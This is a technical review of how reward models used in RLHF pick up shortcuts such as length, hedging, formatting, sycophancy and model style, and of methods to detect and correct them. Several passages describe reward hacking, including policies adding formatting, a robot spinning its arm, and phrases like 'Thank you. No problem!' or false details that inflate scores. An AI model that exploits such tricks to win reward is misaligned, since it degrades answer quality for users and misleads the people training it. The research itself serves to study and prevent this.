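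A small penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a plain correct answer is arguably better than a hedged one, but the penalty shouldn't be large enough to put a wrong answer above a correct one. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time, although admitting uncertainty about a wrong answer is better than stating it flatly. AllenAI's model was an exception on one set of trivia questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

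A hedge may help a reward model detect wrong answers that it can't otherwise recognise. But the newer models usually scored a correct answer higher without a hedge even on questions where they could already identify the right answer, so they weren't using hedges only when they couldn't identify it.

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only the questions on which the reward model had scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the rate at which the models favored it ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. The rate for AllenAI's model was 58%.

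DeBERTa agreed with correct suggestions only 60% of the time, although it had previously ranked the right answer first on all these questions. So the added sentence seems to disturb its judgement in general, as well as pulling it towards the user's answer. The newer models agreed with correct suggestions 84% to 99.6% of the time.

A linear correction reduced the effects of length and hedging, but it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without unwanted side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. This may be because users are sometimes right, which makes agreement a partially informative feature.

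Fein and colleagues tested for position bias by moving the correct option between positions A, B, C and D. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on one set of questions to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on another. When they listed the options in a sentence instead, DeBERTa did better if the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first.

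### Recognising where a response came from

A reward model may also learn to recognise which language model wrote a response. Fein and colleagues tested for this using 4,800 responses from 24 language models. For each of ten reference language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, adjusting for length. They correlated this measure of style with the reward.

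The average correlation was about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reference models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Style would then account for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for those models. Fein and colleagues describe the rewards as contaminated by style, but they did not hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers than the others, answers that resemble its writing should score higher.

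Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how training produces such preferences. They trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five, so they could measure how much better the model predicted a comparison when its training data included it. This difference is called counterfactual memorisation. They then used 84 features of the responses, and information about the users and the language models, to predict which comparisons the reward model had to memorise.

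The responses in the PRISM dataset came from 21 language models, and which one wrote a response was one of the best predictors of the reward model's performance. The reward model strongly favoured responses from some language models, largely the ones that people also preferred. When people chose a response from a less popular language model, the reward model did somewhat worse on comparisons from its training data and much worse on new ones.

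In the second dataset, COMMUNITY, one language model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, so there was no such clue. Information about the users helped to predict which comparisons the reward model had to memorise, mainly because the model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second recruitment wave meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and conclude that the reward model had memorised a trait specific to how the dataset was collected.

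However, the reward model was never given anyone's education level or recruitment date, so it could have identified these users only through their prompts and choices. The users may have had different preferences, which the model could not predict from the rest of the data. If so, it would be wrong to treat their comparisons as an artefact.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models readily learned to favour long responses and ones that complied with the request, but had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised comparisons often had very short winning responses, sometimes a single word. So a reward model can fit the counterexamples to a shortcut in its training data and still apply the shortcut to new responses. These results are correlational, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison was held out only five times.

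Recognising which model produced a response can be a very effective way to predict preferences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives examples from DPO data in which one language model writes the preferred responses and another writes the rejected ones. For some pairs of models, length alone separated the two models' responses. In one pair the lengths were similar, but simple measurements of style still separated the responses. Benchmarks can also reward this shortcut. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test for reward models that score generated videos, compares them with a predictor that knows only which two systems made the videos. This predictor matched 74.1% to 78.2% of the human labels on existing benchmarks, more than the best reward model in the study.

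### Is length spurious at all?

The case for calling length spurious is that adding words without adding content doesn't improve an answer. Hu and colleagues dispute this account in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025). According to Fein and colleagues' summary, Hu and colleagues argue that a spurious correlation alone doesn't explain the bias well, and that it is better to separate a response's desirability from its information density.

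Length is a sign of quality when answers have the same density of relevant facts, but a longer answer is worse when the extra words add no information. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from each relevant fact and loses 0.01 points for each word. An answer with three facts in 60 words is worth 2.4 points. Doubling its length at the same density gives six facts and 4.8 points, while doubling it with padding leaves three facts and 1.8 points.

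The two sides can agree on this example, because whether length counts as spurious depends on whether the list of features includes the amount of information. The choice of features affects what developers try to remove, because a correction that makes scores independent of length will also remove credit for information. Fein and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who observed that attempts to fix length bias often overcorrect.

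People still disagree about whether a longer answer with the same content is better when the user prefers it. It is better if quality means user satisfaction, but not if quality means accuracy and usefulness. Preference data can't resolve this disagreement or show how common the preference is. In one dataset from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, but the preferred ones may also have contained more information. Users also sometimes choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from Arena comparisons in which the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and at least as heavily formatted.

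Fein and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by using maths problems, where both short and long solutions can be correct. They count a reward model as biased only if length makes it choose a wrong solution over a right one. By that standard, all five models have a length bias.

### Why test accuracy can hide the damage

Skywork-Llama-8B is 89.4% accurate on RewardBench 2, although it scores an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in almost three quarters of the GSM8K comparisons. A shortcut lowers accuracy only on test pairs where it favours the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in datasets, found that surface features predict many of RewardBench 2's labels. Length and formatting were informative in one part of the benchmark, and apologetic refusals were informative in the safety part. Refusing may well be the right response to a dangerous request,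 but a reward model that recognises only the apology will also do well on those pairs.

The size of a feature's effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose a reward model scores a response by its quality plus 0.3 points for each item in a bulleted list. In the test pairs, the better response is always 2 points higher in quality, and the two responses never differ by more than five list items. The shortcut changes the margin by at most 1.5 points, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

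A policy could also write a response that is 2 points worse but has ten more list items, and the reward model would score it 1 point higher. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, this 1-point difference multiplies the odds of the worse kind of response by about 22,000. Even if the reference policy wrote the better kind 1,000 times as often, the optimised policy would write the worse kind 22 times as often. The damage comes from the quality that the policy gives up to add list items, even if the items themselves are harmless.

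Best-of-n selection is safer in this example because it only chooses among responses the language model already writes. With 16 samples, a response of the worse kind would appear less than 2% of the time. Fein and colleagues' results also suggest the effect can be small. When they used the reward models to choose among 64 solutions to each maths problem, removing the length signal from the scores raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

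Reinforcement learning can make rare responses common, so the optimised policy's responses (the policy-induced distribution) may contain combinations of features that are almost absent from the preference data. High accuracy on test pairs from the same source as the preference data is weak evidence that the reward model scores such responses correctly.

### From a few hundred pairs to a policy's habits

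In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) followed a format bias from the preference data to the reward model and then to the policy. They first tested seven existing preference models, including GPT-4 as a judge, on pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. For six of the models, the version with bold text won 77.5% to 99% of comparisons. For the seventh, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, it won 37.5%.

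They then removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of a response always won. They trained new reward models on the resulting data, with separate models for bold text and lists. The table shows how often the formatted version won on 200 test pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Bold text wins | List wins |
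|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The biased data, at 0.70%, amounted to at most about 500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also take the 57.5% in the first row as evidence that filtering doesn't remove all the bias, but with 200 test pairs this could partly be chance.

So few pairs are enough partly because of how Zhang and colleagues built them. The two responses in each pair differ only in formatting, so no other feature can explain the label and keep the reward model from learning about formatting. The rest of the data also contained no losing responses with formatting. In ordinary preference data, formatting varies together with content and sometimes appears in the losing response, so the same share of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

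Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train policies. In their first experiment, a Llama 3 chat model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst of the five, and the researchers trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO. The chat model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and after training it used more of both. This happened with all four reward models, including the one trained without any biased pairs.

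A second experiment compared offline with online training, starting from a model that used much less formatting. Offline DPO collects all the responses before training, while online iterative DPO collects them in rounds, so the reward model scores what the policy has learned to write so far. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the online policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000, and it later used considerably more. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model also scores new responses during training, increased formatting more than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n selection exploits the biases as well.

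In the main online comparison, the reward model's training data contained 0.7% biased pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists, which is more than 1% in total, though the study also includes online runs with a smaller share of biased pairs. The offline result with unbiased data shows that some of the increase would probably have happened without the biased pairs. The experiments also counted formatting but did not measure how much quality the policies lost to it.

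### When optimisation leaves the training data behind

The loss of quality is easier to measure in simulated robots, where researchers can write down the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the true reward to label comparisons between recorded robot movements. They trained a reward model on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

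| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one. The failures therefore came from the reward model, not from a poor search for high reward.

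In the reaching task, the policy folded the robot's arm and spun it as fast as it could. Speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small weight. The policy could then raise its score by spinning the arm far faster than in the recorded movements. When Tien and colleagues removed distractor features, which are inputs such as joint speeds that have no effect on the true reward, performance improved almost in proportion to the number they removed.

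Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the reward model's mistake involved a core feature. In most of the recorded movements, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it closer to the mouth, so the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Larger reward models did not reliably solve the problem. On the reaching task, performance rose with network size at first, then fell below that of the smallest network, even with the largest dataset. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between two of the learned rewards and the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was slightly closer on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that the policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

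Errors in the labels had a similar effect. Some reward models trained on noisy preferences had a validation accuracy of 99.5% but produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but the other two tasks improved only slightly with more comparisons. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because it consists of all possible pairs of just 324 recorded movements. A simulated running robot was an exception to the general pattern. Its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, and with the largest dataset the learned reward correctly favoured the better policy.

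These reward models were small networks trained from scratch, so the failures may differ in size in language models. RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Tien and colleagues tried penalising movement away from the training data, and performance became even worse. They estimated the distance with a separate network, which is less reliable than calculating it directly from the two policies' probabilities, as developers can in RLHF. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, formatting increased even with an RLHF-style penalty.

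Language reward models may be more like those in another robot experiment, in which Tien and colleagues hid part of what determined the true reward. When the reward model for a feeding task could not observe the food, the policy trained on it still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the failure arose because the reward model lacked information it needed to learn what the task was.

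## How can a shortcut be detected?

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary test pairs while relying on a shortcut, so researchers have to test how its score depends on particular features. The simplest test compares the average reward of responses with a feature to that of responses without it. This requires only a named feature and some scored responses, but the difference in averages also includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the feature.

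Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for a correct answer and 0.2 for a long one, and subtracts 1 for typos. An auditor uses it to score 50 long and 50 short answers. Of the long answers, 80% are correct and none has typos. Of the short ones, 20% are correct, and 40% have typos, regardless of correctness. The long answers average 2.6 points and the short ones 0.2. Only 0.2 of the 2.4-point difference comes from length, and the rest comes from correctness and typos. If the model instead subtracted 0.2 points for length, the long answers would still average 2.0 points more, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model rewards length.

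A correlation between length and reward can't show whether the model rewards length itself or something that makes good answers longer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this problem remains even with infinite data. A correlation test can also miss a shortcut if the long answers in the audit happen to be worse.

### Regression on many features

Regression estimates the effect of each feature with the other listed features held fixed. In the example, a regression on length and correctness lowers the estimate for length from 2.4 to 0.6. Adding typos to the list gives the true value of 0.2. The estimate is correct only if the auditor lists every feature that affects the score and varies with length, and the effects are additive.

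Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only one of the two had trained on HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that the training was not meant to teach, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression was

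reward = prompt constant + Σ β_f · (1 if the response has feature f, otherwise 0) + error.

The constant absorbs the differences between prompts that can distort a pooled correlation. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient β_f the feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model with it, on a scale where rewards ran from about −8 to 7. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the second model still gave eloquent responses higher scores. The regression doesn't show whether eloquence should raise the score at all.

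Their second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people rejected. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. The 26% consists of 18% that both models ranked against the label and 8% that only the second model ranked that way.

Many of these pairs may have doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Alignment resistance therefore includes errors in the labels as well as the model's own errors, and it misses any shortcut that agrees with the labels.

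To measure alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They kept the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, then tested which other changes were associated with new ranking errors. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the preferred response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second figure to preferred responses, but its notation refers to rejected ones.) These effects are small, since multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises a 10% error rate to about 11%.

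Regression becomes unreliable when features overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.89, the VIF is 5, and the auditor needs five times as many responses to estimate either effect as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the auditor needs 50 times as many. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* likewise warns that strong correlations between features greatly increase the amount of data needed.

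Revel and colleagues follow the common practice of removing features with a VIF above 5. This makes the remaining coefficients more stable but changes what they mean. Suppose length has no effect on the score, and accuracy raises it by 1 point per standard deviation. If the auditor drops accuracy because its correlation with length is 0.89, the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.89. The auditor would then report a length shortcut that doesn't exist. It would be safer to keep both features and report their combined effect, which the regression can still estimate well.

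### Rewriting the response

A reward model can score any text, so an auditor can also write new responses that contain one of the correlated features without the others. Reber and colleagues define the effect of a property as the average change in reward when only that property changes. They estimate it with counterfactual pairs, made by asking a language model to rewrite a response with the property added or removed.

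The rewriter often changes other things too. GPT-4o corrected typos even when instructed to change nothing else. In the example above, lengthening a short answer would then add 0.2 points for length and, on average, 0.4 for removing typos. Shortening a long answer would subtract only the 0.2 for length, because the long answers had no typos. Averaging the two differences gives an estimate of 0.4, twice the true effect of length.

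RATE corrects for this by rewriting twice. If the response already has the property, the estimate is

reward(property removed, then restored) − reward(property removed).

If it lacks the property, the estimate is

reward(property added) − reward(property added, then removed).

Both texts in each comparison have now been through the rewriter, so neither has typos.

| Method | Estimated effect of length |
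|---|---|
| Difference in average reward | 2.4 |
| Regression on length and correctness | 0.6 |
| Single rewriting | 0.4 |
| Double rewriting | 0.2 |

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it adds or removes the property, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effects of everything else.

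The method was tested on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel affects the reward. This effect should be close to zero, but typos were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect is therefore −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Across the dataset, the correlational and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

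The first assumption is less plausible for length, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. Double rewriting can't cancel such changes. If the long version of an answer is correct 10 percentage points more often than the short version, the estimate in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Double rewriting estimated much smaller effects of length than correlations did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of correlational tests. One of the models was meant to reduce biases in an earlier reward model, including length bias. The improvement looked smaller when measured with double rewriting than with correlations.

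A small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect on some prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured the effect of lists on a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Putting a response in list form changed its reward by only 0.02 points on average over a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. Lists may well improve a how-to guide, so the auditor still has to decide whether an effect is a shortcut.

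### Letting a language model propose the suspects

All these tests require someone to name the feature first. Wang and colleagues use language models to propose candidate features as well as test them. They give a language model several responses to a prompt, along with their rewards, and ask it to suggest properties that the higher-scoring ones share. They then measure the effect of each candidate with rewritten pairs and ask a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better. They keep candidates that raise the reward even though Claude picks the version without them, ask for variations on them, and repeat the process.

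For each pair, they ask a rewriter for one version of a response with the property and one without it. This resembles double rewriting, except that a rewriter told to make minimal edits may leave a response unchanged if it already fits. For the final tests, they use rewriters from three companies so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates in seven of them. On new prompts, ten of the candidates significantly raised the reward and lowered Claude's preference. The strangest was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. One sampled response contained a typo, which led the language model to suggest spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the reward, but extra spaces raised it.

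Another candidate was an unsourced quotation attributed to an official in answers about events that never happened. This led Wang and colleagues to test a broader property, plausible false details about such events. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time.

Some other results are more debatable. In conversations about conspiracy theories, the reward model preferred answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Claude judged the suggestion unfavorably, but some people would consider it good advice. So the method finds disagreements between a reward model and a judge, and would miss any bias they share.

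Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a reward model to see whether the first step would suggest them. It often did, even when they added a lot of noise to the rewards. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the property. Repeated variation can find properties absent from the samples, as it did with the triple spaces, but it is not guaranteed to.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a language model correctly explains a reward model's scores. The researchers gave GPT-4o pairs of responses and asked what the reward model had preferred about the higher-scoring one. They then added the suggested property to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first change raised the reward and the second lowered it.

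Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. Smaller language models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Passing is weak evidence that any one explanation is right, because a quarter would pass by luck if the rewrites moved the reward up or down at random. He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by one of the reward models to identify six possible biases, such as restating the user's situation and adding precise ranges of uncertainty. Language models also helped decide which properties had too little to do with quality, so this method depends partly on their judgement.

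### Searching for failures directly

Another approach searches for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without trying to explain the errors. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to guide the search. It starts with a policy that has learned to write good responses. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. The finished response should be good but have a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM trains a policy on reversed preferences and searches for a high reward instead.

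REFORM was tested on reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad. REFORM found more wrongly scored good responses than random edits or prompts based on a list of attributes did. It had no such advantage for bad responses, where the simpler methods also worked. The reward models were weak, with 63% and 69% accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so failures were probably easier to find than in a stronger model.

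REFORM searches only text that the policy is likely to write. It also relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished responses, although the model was trained on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to work out what the wrongly scored responses have in common and test that explanation, for example with counterfactual pairs.

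### Looking inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder can extract candidate features from the reward model's activations. It is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a repeated phrase.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on six layers of a roughly 7-billion-parameter reward model, using about 32,000 features per layer. They studied the 2,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF with the largest differences in reward. They used a fast approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then deleted these one at a time and recomputed the rewards.

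One feature responded to "I don't know". Deleting it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for thanking the user. Riggs and Brinkmann used these findings to write responses with undeservedly high scores. For instance, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably.

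A reader of their post traced the penalty for web addresses to the training data. The string "https://" appeared only in the losing response in 940 comparisons and only in the winning one in 199, so preferring the response without an address was right in 83% of these cases.

Riggs and Brinkmann did not test whether autoencoders find more than people do by reading high-scoring responses and testing their guesses. Autoencoders can reveal unintended changes in a rewritten response, but they miss features they haven't learned to represent, and their features in the later layers were harder to interpret.

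Later work uses autoencoders in other ways. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety. This selection is again based on correlation, since a feature can differ between the responses without affecting the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that people can trace a reward to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small scoring layer on features related to preferences. Both of these methods make scores easier to inspect, but people still have to interpret the features correctly.

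### When two features carry the same signal

Deleting one feature at a time can miss a shortcut if another feature carries the same signal. Suppose a reward model gives extra points to responses that look well formatted, and a response contains both a list and bold text. The table shows the extra points under two possible rules.

| Rule | List and bold | List only | Bold only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
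| 1 point for each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 points for either or both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under the second rule, deleting only the bold text or only the list doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it by 2 points. An auditor who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that formatting doesn't affect the score. Even a perfect counterfactual test can give a misleadingly small average. If 90% of the responses contain lists, bold text affects the score in only the other 10%, so its average effect is 0.2 points. Adding bold text to plain responses would show the full 2-point effect.

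Riggs and Brinkmann found a similar problem in their reward model. The model gave low rewards to answers that repeated earlier text, and deleting the main feature for repetition closed only part of the reward gap between these answers and others. They then found a second feature that responded to punctuation after repeated text. Deleting both features closed most of the gap in one example, but some of the gap remained across several questions. The model also penalized web addresses, and deleting the five most important features for that penalty did not fully remove it.

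The remaining gap is consistent with redundancy, because several features seem to carry parts of the same signal, but it could also come from information the autoencoder failed to capture or from other differences between the answers. To test for redundancy, researchers would have to delete the features separately and together, then check whether the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

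Retraining without a feature also doesn't show how much the original model relied on it. Li and colleagues' reward model for POVID was almost as accurate when they trained it without images, but the original could still have relied on them. When developers judge a correction with a test set built around one feature, they can also miss the reward model's reliance on a substitute feature.

The work of testing combinations grows quickly with the number of features. The 19 features in SEAL form 171 pairs, which is manageable, but 32,000 autoencoder features form about 512 million. Auditors can reduce the work by grouping features that tend to occur together and deleting each group. If deleting a group changes the score, they can test smaller groups within it to find which features are responsible.

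## Can different preference data prevent shortcuts?

A reward model can learn to distinguish quality from length only if the two do not always vary together in the comparison data. When the winner of every pair leads by the same amount on accuracy and length, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Pairs of equally long responses in which the more accurate one wins show how much of that sum is the weight on accuracy. Pairs of equally accurate responses in which the longer one wins half the time show that the weight on length should be zero. In this example, adding either kind of pair to the original data would determine both weights.

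Ordinary datasets contain few such pairs, so several methods manufacture them.

### Building the missing pairs

Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced RRM (robust reward model) in 2024. It makes new preference pairs by shuffling responses between prompts. In some pairs, RRM labels a response to the actual prompt as better than a response to a different prompt. The off-topic response is often longer or better formatted, so length and formatting no longer predict these labels. In other pairs, both responses come from other prompts, and RRM labels them a tie.

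Liu and colleagues reported that RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5%. Mao and colleagues also found that RRM beat ordinary training, though their own method did better.

Shuffling is easy and doesn't require knowing which features are spurious. But off-topic responses are easy to reject, so these pairs mostly teach the model to check relevance and do little to teach it to tell a true answer from a confident false one to the same question. As Moya and colleagues point out, two responses to different prompts also usually differ in core content, so RRM's ties affect the weights on core features as well as those on spurious ones.

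In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, published at the AAAI conference, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) target only length. They generate pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. They report that the resulting reward model was less biased by length and that policies trained with it wrote more concise answers. Moya and colleagues note that this method and RRM both keep many of the added pairs after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

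Crome, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), starts from the core features instead. A language model lists what makes an answer to the question good, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of those respects. Crome also adds pairs labeled as ties, whose responses differ mainly in other ways. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improves average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4% over standard methods. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but its list of core features must be correct, and its rewrites can have the side effects that Reber and colleagues found. If the rewriter adds two sentences whenever it corrects a mistake, the preferred response in those new pairs will again be longer as well as more accurate.

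### Asking annotators for the reason

Annotators could also say why they preferred a response. In the Everest example, if an annotator wrote "A gives the right temperature", developers would learn that the annotator chose A for its accuracy, which a label recording only the winner doesn't show. Developers could then write a hedged version of the right answer and a confident version of the wrong one, and label the first as better.

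In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which example they preferred and which features of an example they liked. Their models learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than models trained on the choices alone. The rewards were linear in known features, which makes a stated reason easy to use. With free text, someone first has to connect the reason to properties of the response.

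People may also be wrong about why they preferred an answer. An annotator swayed by a confident tone will probably report that the answer seemed correct, and a developer who builds new pairs from that report will mistake the annotator's bias for evidence that the answer was accurate.

### What a tie teaches

Moya and colleagues proposed tie training alongside their theory of why models keep relying on spurious features. The method uses only the second kind of pair. Developers collect pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, choose each winner at random, and add the pairs to the ordinary comparisons without changing the loss.

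Let d be the difference in spurious features between the two responses in a tie, and let m = β θ_s · d be the margin between them. The core difference is zero, so the tie has no effect on the core weights. Averaged over the two possible labels, one training step changes the spurious weights by

−learning rate × (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

On average, this step moves the margin towards zero. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good responses higher by a margin of 2, which implies an 88% chance that it wins. If the longer response is labelled better, the prediction error is 0.12 and the weight on length rises a little. If the shorter one is labelled better, the error is 0.88 and the weight falls much further, so on average it falls. At a margin of zero, both errors are 0.5 and the two steps cancel.

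Ties also avoid the loss of signal that comes with blocking. Core features can't predict the winner of a tie, so the error averages 0.5 over the two labels, whatever the model has learned about quality.

The labels have to be balanced. If the longer response won every tie, the ties would teach the model to reward length.

### How many ties does it take?

In the earlier numerical example, the approximate loss gave the spurious feature more weight than the core feature, so the model misranked pairs in which the better response had one unit more of the core feature but one unit less of the spurious one.

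If a fraction α of the training data consists of ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, the approximate solution becomes

θ* = (2α/β) · (α Σ + (1 − α) Σ_tie)⁻¹ μ.

Σ_tie contains the average products of the feature differences in the ties. For exact ties, all its entries are zero except those for spurious features. If the spurious feature differs by +1 or −1 in every tie, the weights in the example change as follows (before multiplying by 2/β):

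| Share of ties | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin on the misranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.295 | 0.328 | −0.033 |
| 10% | 0.315 | 0.267 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.338 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.366 | 0.108 | 0.258 |

With 25% ties, the model ranks the pair correctly. A share of 4% would have been enough, because the model barely misranked it.

The core weight rises even though no tie acts on it directly. Without ties, the spurious feature explains some of the labels and takes weight that would otherwise go to the core feature. As the share of ties grows, the core weight approaches 0.4, its value without the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues found the same in a linear model with five features of each kind, where ties moved the core weights about 80% of the way to the solution that uses only core features.

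With one core and one spurious feature, the effect on the spurious weight has a simple form. Let T be the average squared spurious difference in the ties. Then

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs² + Σ_cc · T · (1 − α)/α).

Ties affect only the denominator, which they always increase, so they can shrink the spurious weight arbitrarily close to zero but never reverse its sign. Ties with a larger spurious difference shrink the weight faster because T grows with the square of that difference. With several spurious features, Moya and colleagues prove that reliance falls only under a further assumption that excludes ties whose differences interact badly with the existing correlations.

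The approximation exaggerated the original problem, but ties also help under the full logistic loss. If the better response always wins, the spurious weight (multiplied by β) tends to zero in long training with ties, rather than to 1.10 as it does without them. If annotators pick the better response in 90% of pairs, 25% ties lower the spurious weight from 0.62 to about 0.30 and raise the core weight from 0.78 to about 0.90.

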